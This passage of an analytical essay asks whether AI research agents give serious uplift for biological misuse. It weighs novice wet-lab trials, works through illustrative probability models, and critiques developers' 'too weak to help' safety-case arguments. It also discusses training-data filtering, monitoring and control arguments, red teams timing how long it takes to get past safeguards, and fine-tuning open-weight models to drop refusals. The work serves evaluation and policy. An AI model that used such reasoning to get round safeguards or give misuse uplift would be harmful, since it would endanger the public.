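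These figures give a rough idea of what better advice could achieve. The success rate among people who requested materials was the share with a workable plan times the share of those who then succeeded:

$$\frac{29}{60} \times \frac{12}{29} \approx 0.48 \times 0.41 \approx 0.20$$

Perfect advice would raise the first factor to 1. If the second stayed the same, the success rate would rise from 20% to 41%, and most people would still fail within the eight weeks. The 41% may be too high, because the people who chose well may also have been more careful at the bench. But better models might also help with the bench work, which would raise the second factor.

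Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. They expect that future trials could find more uplift, but they base this prediction only on the models' answers. No new group of novices used those answers in a laboratory.

### Materials, equipment and failed attempts

Active Site's participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials. Staff also arranged for a company to check the DNA participants made and return results within 24 hours. Hong and colleagues deliberately left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory, so the trial did not measure how much AI would help with either. Someone working alone would have to do both, and a seller or landlord might become suspicious.

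Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, review the evidence and conclude that AI mostly helps with digital tasks, while physical execution remains a substantial barrier. They describe DNA manufacture as an important control point, because a digital design has to be made into a physical molecule before anyone can use it, and suppliers can check orders. This protection depends on how well suppliers check orders. Commercial DNA is widely available, and some laboratories now have benchtop machines that make it.

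A weapons programme also has later stages, including larger-scale production and testing, and each needs different skills. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley notes that both the US and Soviet programmes at times had contamination problems they could not overcome. Secrecy also makes learning harder, because people hiding a project cannot freely ask for help or share what went wrong.

Failed attempts take time even when they teach something. If each attempt takes $d$ weeks and succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the average time to a first success is

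$$\frac{d}{p}$$

With $d = 3$ and $p = 0.2$, that is 15 weeks. An agent that cuts a month of reading to an hour does not change this figure unless its advice also raises $p$. A wrong detail in the report lowers $p$, so an error can waste months, as the experts who tested ChatGPT agent warned.

Automation could remove some of the manual work. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) discusses AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University where AI agents turn plain-language requests into experiments and run the instruments. Its users need much less practical skill. But people still built the laboratory, prepared and replenished its supplies, and dealt with some equipment failures. The demonstrations involved only DNA and similar molecules, not living cells. The laboratory's operators supply the expertise that users would otherwise need, and they could refuse a dangerous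 request.

### Are the remaining barriers holding?

On one reading, the work left after the literature review has always been the main obstacle. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley points out that people have predicted since the 1980s that each new technology would make biological weapons easy to produce, yet programmes have kept failing because of problems with skills, organisation and fitting the stages together. The Active Site result surprised most of the experts and professional forecasters who had predicted a larger effect, and some of them lowered their estimates of the risk, according to one of the trial's senior researchers in an account from METR (2026), an AI evaluation group.

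The other view is that these barriers are falling. Brent and McKelvey argue that a model can put into words much of what makes a technical project succeed. A Belfer Center report suggests that models can substitute for some know-how that used to take decades to acquire. The corrected mistakes in the DNA task are the best evidence for this view, because they concern advice that real novices needed and did not get.

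The evidence supports each reading for a different part of the work. Models are getting better at anything a person can describe in words or pictures, including much troubleshooting, and basic manual skills were never a very high barrier for someone with a laboratory and a few months. There is much less evidence that models help people obtain materials, scale up a process or organise a team. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports a forecast that reflects this difference. If a repeat of the trial found that AI multiplied novices' success by five, forecasters would expect the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak only to double.

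Novices may also be the wrong people to study. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with basic university training could gain more than complete beginners, because they can ask precise questions and judge the answers. In one study they cite, junior researchers used an AI system to plan and carry out successful gene-editing experiments. Organised groups can pool their skills, and insiders already have a laboratory, so several of the barriers that stopped Active Site's participants would not stop them. METR calls for trials with experts to start soon, but warns that they will be much harder to run. Trials also go out of date quickly. Four new frontier models came out during Active Site's trial.

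## Does cheap literature review undermine claims that a model is too weak to help?

If a model makes literature review easy, its failure at a harmful task doesn't show that it gives people no serious help with that task. Developers draw that conclusion in a common form of the inability argument, but it holds only if people could already easily do everything the model can do. It also doesn't follow that the model must be dangerous. How much an agent helps depends largely on how often people without one fail to compile the literature, and nobody has measured that well.

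### The argument in three steps

The argument runs as follows:

1. Working alone, the model fails the harmful task.
2. So it gives people no serious help with that task.
3. So it is safe to release.

Developers seldom put it this bluntly. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) comes fairly close when it calls a model's lack of "the requisite capability" a core argument that misuse is implausible and that heightened safeguards are therefore unnecessary.

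Establishing even the first step takes a lot of work. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) gives a template for doing so. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). In the template, a red team, whose job is to think like attackers, lists the strategies people could use to cause a catastrophe with an unrestricted model. The team then designs proxy tasks, safe tasks chosen so that a model that fails them could not carry out the listed strategies either.

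The developer has to show that the model fails these tasks even after extra training on them, and that such training would have revealed the ability if it existed. The developer must also show that the red team is about as resourceful as real attackers, and that the model will stay incapable for as long as people can use it.

That last condition is a problem for a deep research agent, because the agent can use whatever scientists publish after the test. A paper published in March can let it answer a question it failed in February, even though the model hasn't changed. Outsiders may also build a better scaffold than the one the developer tested. Clymer and colleagues therefore want developers to show a margin of safety, for example by showing that the model also fails easier versions of a dangerous task. They think such arguments can be very strong for weak models but extend poorly to powerful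 ones. Developers may also learn too late that the margin has gone. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reported that some experts thought testing was falling behind the models, so that demonstrated performance was becoming a less reliable guide to what the models could do in practice.

### What the second step assumes

Suppose the first step is sound. The archivist with the acetate film can set up a cold store but does not know the chemistry well enough to choose the right conditions. The agent can compile that chemistry, though it can't set up anything itself.

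| Part of the project | Archivist alone | Agent alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compile the chemistry | Probably fails | Succeeds | Succeed |
| Set up the cold store | Succeeds | Fails | Succeed |
| Whole project | Probably fails | Fails | Succeed |

The agent would fail a test that required it to complete the whole project alone. GPT-2, an early and very weak language model, would fail too, although it would be no use to the archivist.

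The second step is valid when the parts a model can do are ones that people could already do with little effort. This was true of GPT-2, which could do almost nothing useful, and roughly true of a chatbot that explained textbook concepts to someone who owned the textbook. For an agent that compiles scattered literature, it is true only if people could already compile that literature with little effort, and in medicine this work has taken trained teams more than a year on average.

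Testing a model alone is especially uninformative for physical projects. A research agent without laboratory equipment fails every task that must be finished in a laboratory, however good its advice is. Such a test comes closer to measuring the actual risk in hacking, where most of the work happens on a computer.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) gives an inability argument for hacking that avoids much of this problem. It defines inability as a system being unable to do something "even absent any safeguards", but its argument also covers what people can do with the system. Each threat has an actor, a method and a target. A model "cannot uplift" a technical non-expert if that person, using the model, still performs below the level of a cybersecurity apprentice, the next tier up. To set those levels, testers need to know how well non-experts and apprentices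 perform with internet search alone. They then test the model with tools and scaffolding and, where the threat requires it, test people using the model.

This is a much better argument, but the tiers don't capture gains in speed or in the number of attempts. A novice who does novice-level work five times faster stays in the same tier, as does a group that can make ten attempts instead of one. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that later versions should cover larger and more frequent attacks. They also warn that an inability argument is less credible without reliable data on how much models help people.

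To check the second step directly, a developer could list the parts of a project that the model does well, then measure how long each part takes people without the model and how often they fail. The two measurements can lead to very different conclusions.

### Time saved and chance of success

Suppose literature work takes up 30% of a project, and an agent makes it 20 times faster. The share of the original time that remains is

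$$0.7 + \frac{0.3}{20} = 0.715$$

so total time falls by only 28.5%. In a ten-month project, three months of reading shrink to less than five days, but the project still takes more than seven months. An agent that did the reading instantly would save only 30%. Judged this way, the help is real but modest.

Now suppose that success requires good information and also requires everything else to go right. Without the agent, a person has a 0.2 chance of getting good information and a 0.05 chance of managing the rest. If the agent raises the first chance to 0.8, the overall chance of success goes from

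$$0.2 \times 0.05 = 0.01 \qquad \text{to} \qquad 0.8 \times 0.05 = 0.04$$

Out of 1,000 people who try, 40 succeed instead of 10. Nearly all of them still fail, but the number of successes has quadrupled.

#### Why the results differ

The time calculation adds up the time each stage takes. It assumes that everybody eventually finishes the reading, learns the same things with or without the agent, and completes the project, so the reading affects only how long the project takes. The second calculation multiplies the chances of success at each stage and ignores time. It assumes that most people who try to compile the literature alone never get it right, however long they spend. Both could describe the same project, because a stage can take few of the hours and cause many of the failures, as the search can in a systematic review.

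In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb model production in which output depends on the qualities of many tasks multiplied together. They find that automation can't be fully judged one task at a time, because automating one task changes the return to automating the others. Workers also spend the time they save on the remaining tasks. If the people in the example used their extra months to raise their chance of managing everything else from 0.05 to 0.07, their overall chance of success would be 5.6% instead of 4%.

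The 4% could also be too high, because it treats the two chances as independent. People who can compile a literature unaided are probably better than average at the rest of the project too. Suppose they have a 5% chance of managing the rest, while the additional people who get good information only because of the agent have a 1% chance. The overall chance is then

$$0.2 \times 0.05 + 0.6 \times 0.01 = 0.016$$

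The agent has raised the number of successes by 60%, which is still a serious increase but a long way from quadrupling it.

The result depends even more on the starting figure of 0.2. If people without AI already got good information 80% of the time, a perfect agent could raise the overall chance only from 4% to 5%. All these numbers are illustrative. A developer who claims that help with the literature is unimportant needs evidence about that starting figure, which a test of the model alone doesn't provide.

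#### How saved time becomes a better chance

The two measures are connected, because people who need less time are less likely to give up. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, build this into a model of uplift. Let $p(t)$ be the chance that someone who invests time $t$ succeeds, and let $f(t)$ describe how the time people are willing to invest varies. The average chance of success is

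$$P = \int_0^\infty p(t)\, f(t)\, dt$$

Suppose a project takes 24 months, and people drop out at a steady rate, lasting 6 months on average. The share still working at the end is $e^{-24/6}$, or 1.8%. If an agent cuts the project by 28.5%, to about 17 months, the share roughly triples to 5.7%. If people lasted 24 months on average, it would rise only from 37% to 49%. Saving time therefore produces a larger proportional increase in the number of people who finish when people tend to give up early.

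Clymer and colleagues call theirs a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, quantified a similar chain of stages for one scenario, an epidemic caused by a lone attacker. Righetti estimated that the annual probability would rise from 0.15% to 1.0% if AI enabled another 10% of science and engineering graduates to complete the laboratory stage and also helped attackers plan, with no new safeguards. The 90% ranges, 0.02% to 1.4% before and 0.15% to 13% after, overlap a great deal. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records reviewed the work, and their median estimates rose from 0.1% to 0.6%.

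The estimate illustrates how a gain at some stages affects the total. However, it concerns laboratory skill and planning, so it doesn't measure the effect of cheaper literature review.

### Objections and replies

#### The information was public anyway

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) suggest in a footnote to *Deep Ignorance* that a model that has to search for harmful information probably offers limited uplift, because a person could use the same search tool directly.

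They are right about any single fact that one query finds. The archivist can look up the year a factory stopped making acetate film as easily as an agent can. They are also largely right about experts working in their own field, and about any subject that already has a good published review. But when the answer depends on forty papers that use different names for the same thing, they are only repeating the assumption in the second step, that compiling the literature takes little work.

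In the novice study by Zhang and colleagues, participants who had only the public web did badly. Their tests also required judgement that may not be in print, so poor searching explains only part of the failure. A cleaner test would count how many people can use a plain search engine to answer harmless questions whose answers are entirely in print but spread over several papers. If most people could answer them, the objection would hold for questions of that kind.

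#### Literature was never the bottleneck

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) describes biological misuse as a chain of steps that continues from data into laboratory work, testing and release. Information is an early step, so worrying about it may seem pointless if the later steps are much harder.

That reasoning works for time, as the 28.5% figure illustrates, but not for probabilities. In the second calculation, everything else was only a quarter as likely to go right as the information stage, yet improving the information quadrupled the number of successes. The harder steps did not cancel the gain, because each additional person who got through the information stage could attempt the rest.

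The exception is when the chance of managing everything else is zero, because better information then changes nothing. A small group that wants a nuclear weapon but cannot get fissile material is close to this case. For biology, the small and uncertain benefit in the laboratory trial suggests that much of the gain is lost at later stages. The objection is therefore a good reason to expect most attempts to keep failing, but it gives little support to the claim that a model provides no serious help.

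#### Errors mislead novices

Experts who tested these systems found confidently stated mistakes that could waste months. Novices are the least able to notice such mistakes, so an unreliable agent might hurt a novice more than it helps.

An agent's accuracy has to be compared with how well the user would have done without it. A novice who would find good information only 20% of the time alone is better off with any agent that provides it more often than that. An experienced researcher who would be right 90% of the time could do worse by trusting an agent that is right 80% of the time. By this measure, an agent's errors are the weakest safeguard against misuse by people who would probably have failed without it. The calculation leaves out time lost on a wrong path, which could reverse the result for someone who can make only one attempt. In the novice study, however, people with AI were clearly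 more accurate overall, even though they were often sure of wrong answers.

A model's errors are also a weak basis for a safety claim because developers are working to remove them. Newer models have stopped making several of the mistakes that caused novices to fail in the laboratory trial. A developer who relies on such mistakes would have to check that each new version still makes them.

#### Ordinary search now includes AI

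Zhang and colleagues kept their internet-only control group away from Google's AI summaries. Such control groups are becoming artificial, because hardly anyone searches without AI summaries by default. A new research agent may add little compared with the search that people actually use.

Suppose the chance of getting good information is 0.2 with plain search, 0.6 with the AI search everybody already has, and 0.8 with a new agent. The new agent makes success four times as likely as plain search does, but only a third more likely than existing AI search does. Someone deciding whether to withhold the agent should look mainly at the increase from 0.6 to 0.8, because people would still have AI search without it. The increase from 0.2 to 0.8 is the one needed to decide whether protections that date from when people had only plain search are still adequate.

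Anyone who raises this objection also gives up the original claim that the model is too weak to help. If ordinary search can now compile literature, compiling it is no longer a barrier for anyone, and the new agent adds little because other AI tools are already strong. A developer can reasonably argue that its model adds little to what others offer, but this depends on competitors' products and stops being true if competitors restrict them.

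### Removing dangerous knowledge from training data

A developer might try to defend the claim that a model is too weak to help by keeping hazardous subjects out of its training data, which should leave it with no such knowledge to provide. O'Brien and colleagues tested this idea by training language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. In the strictest version, they removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list related to dual-use biology, which was 8% or 9% of the documents.

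In closed-book tests, the filtered models did no better than chance on one set of questions that did not let them compare the answer choices, while their general knowledge showed no apparent loss. Their ignorance largely survived further training on about 300 million tokens of text on the missing subject. By that measure, filtering was more than ten times as resistant to such training as earlier methods.

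The open-book results were very different. The team had another model write a multiple-choice question about each of 1,000 biology paper abstracts, and the filtered models performed well when given the abstract along with the question. Filtering had removed facts but left the ability to read, which is mostly what a research agent needs. An agent that knew no film chemistry could still take a reaction rate from a paper and report it to the archivist.

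This test was easier than real research because each model received the one abstract it needed. An agent would have to find the paper first, and a model that doesn't know a field may not know its vocabulary, so filtering might make an agent's searches worse. O'Brien and colleagues did not test that, and their small models were not agents.

They found that a second defence, circuit breaking, could help. It uses training to scramble a model's internal processing of a chosen subject, and models with this defence had trouble using even an abstract they were given. But none of the defences held up when the team combined open-book access with further training on the subject.

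Milder filtering may have little effect even in closed-book tests. OpenAI cut several biology-related datasets by about half when it trained gpt-oss, an open-weight model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained without this cut, and found no substantial difference in biology. Because about half the data remained, the result is only weak evidence about strict filtering. Together, the two studies suggest that a developer can use strict filtering as one layer of protection, but cannot cite a model's poor closed-book results as proof that a system with a search tool is harmless.

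### What a developer can argue instead

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that early safety cases would rely on inability arguments, and that later ones would have to explain why dangerous capabilities would not lead to unacceptable harm. A developer of research agents can still start by arguing that its system is too weak to help, but it has to test this with the system and the kinds of people the claim covers.

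#### Test the whole system with people

Testers should evaluate the system people will use, with its search tools switched on and the best scaffold they can build. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, recommends the same approach for a related problem. It warns that combining agents with specialised biology software may create capabilities that are not apparent when testers examine each separately. The same may be true of combining a language model with a search engine.

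The model should be helpful-only, so that refusals do not hide what it can do. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (Lee, Sriram and Erichson, 2026) found that refusals seen in a model alone may not carry over to an agent built on it, so testers should assess refusals separately and on the complete agent. The questions should have no published answer key.

People then need to do the work with and without the system. The number of people needed depends heavily on which result the testers measure. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 1% to 4% in overall success, a trial would need more than 400 people in each group. To have the same chance of detecting the improvement in the literature stage that causes it, from 20% to 80%, a trial would need only about a dozen in each. A trial that counts only finished projects can therefore easily miss a fourfold increase in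 success.

The smaller trial can't show whether better information leads to more finished projects, so developers also need some evidence about the later stages. They can get it from laboratory work on harmless substitutes, or from experts who judge how workable the resulting plans are.

The developer could make a sound inability argument if people with the full system did no better at any important stage and the trial was large enough to rule out a serious improvement. The argument would rest on what people achieved with the system, so it would not need the doubtful second step.

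#### Monitor use and vet users

If the system does help people, the developer has to argue that safeguards prevent them from using that help to cause harm. Safety researchers call this a control argument. The 2025 example by Clymer and colleagues describes a hypothetical assistant that already has dangerous capabilities. Its safeguards resemble those of ChatGPT agent, plus identity checks. A red team measures how much time a determined person would need to get past them, including time lost to bans.

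The developer adds that time to the attacker's project and recalculates the risk. In the ten-month project above, the agent saved about 12 weeks. If the safeguards delayed an attacker by an average of one week for each harmful request, an attacker who needed 15 requests would finish three weeks later than without the agent, while one who needed only three would still finish nine weeks earlier. A research agent can do in one request what used to take a long series of chats, so the same safeguards may delay its users less overall. Clymer and colleagues say that their kind of safety case is hard to make when a few requests could lead to serious harm.

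Delay is also a weaker deterrent for someone who could not have found the information without the agent. That person may accept a project that takes longer with the agent than it would in theory take without it, because without it the project would probably have failed. Developers should therefore estimate how safeguards affect the chance of success as well as the time.

Monitoring has to cover the agent's actions as well as the conversation. The Frontier Model Forum notes that signs of misuse may be spread across the agent's searches and other tool calls, the programs it runs and the data it opens, with nothing suspicious in any single exchange.

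The developer also has to react quickly when a safeguard fails. In the 2025 example, the red team keeps working after release, and the developer fixes any serious weakness or restricts access within a month. When Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden, complete failure of the safeguards, the risk took three months to pass the acceptable level, partly because each harmful project takes a long time. An agent that shortens those projects would leave the developer less time to respond.

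Vetted access lets a developer reserve the strongest functions for people with a legitimate need. The Frontier Model Forum suggests opening powerful tools to trusted users for safety and defensive work before wider release. O'Brien and colleagues propose a version for filtered models, in which the company keeps dual-use knowledge in a separate database that only trusted users' models can consult. That would work for material that is not on the open web, but to restrict material that is, the company would also have to limit what other users' agents can search for and read, which would hinder ordinary biologists.

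### How far open-weight models limit these options

A control argument needs a developer who can keep the safeguards in place. The 2024 template by Clymer and colleagues requires that outsiders be unable to get the model's weights, or parameters. An open-weight model fails this condition by design, and its users can train it to stop refusing requests. Nobody can recall the released copies, so Goemans and colleagues say a safety case for an open model needs more foresight about future threats.

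The developer can still argue mainly that the model is too weak to help, or that it adds little to what is already available. OpenAI made both arguments for gpt-oss in August 2025. Before the release, Wallace and colleagues trained a version to comply with harmful requests and to perform as well as possible on biology tasks with a web browser. They assumed an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. This version scored below o3, which OpenAI had placed below its High threshold, on most of OpenAI's own biology tests. It scored slightly better overall than existing open models. OpenAI concluded that the release would add only a little risk, and went ahead.

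This was a far better test than asking the released model closed-book questions. It allowed for browsing and the loss of refusals, and the comparison with other open models was probably cautious, because OpenAI did not give those models the same extra training. But the tests had no human users, and o3 is a questionable standard for judging a model weak. Participants in the novice study became far more accurate with a set of AI tools that included o3. It is unknown how much of that gain came from o3, but a model that is no better than o3 could still give serious help.

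Comparing a model with existing open models, rather than with a fixed baseline, also has the weakness that each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Developers can't undo these releases once the models are open.

Open models also limit what safeguards on closed models can achieve. On the tests SecureBio ran, the specially trained gpt-oss performed about as well as o3, which OpenAI had released less than four months earlier. Monitoring a closed research agent still makes misuse less convenient and protects against the misuse of any capabilities that open agents lack. But it can't keep literature review difficult for someone willing to download and set up an open model.

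For those users, protection has to come from the other stages of a project, such as suppliers screening orders for synthetic DNA. In the second calculation, the agent raised the chance of success from 1% to 4% by improving the information. To bring that chance back to 1%, measures like screening would have to cut the chance of managing everything else from 5% to 1.25%.
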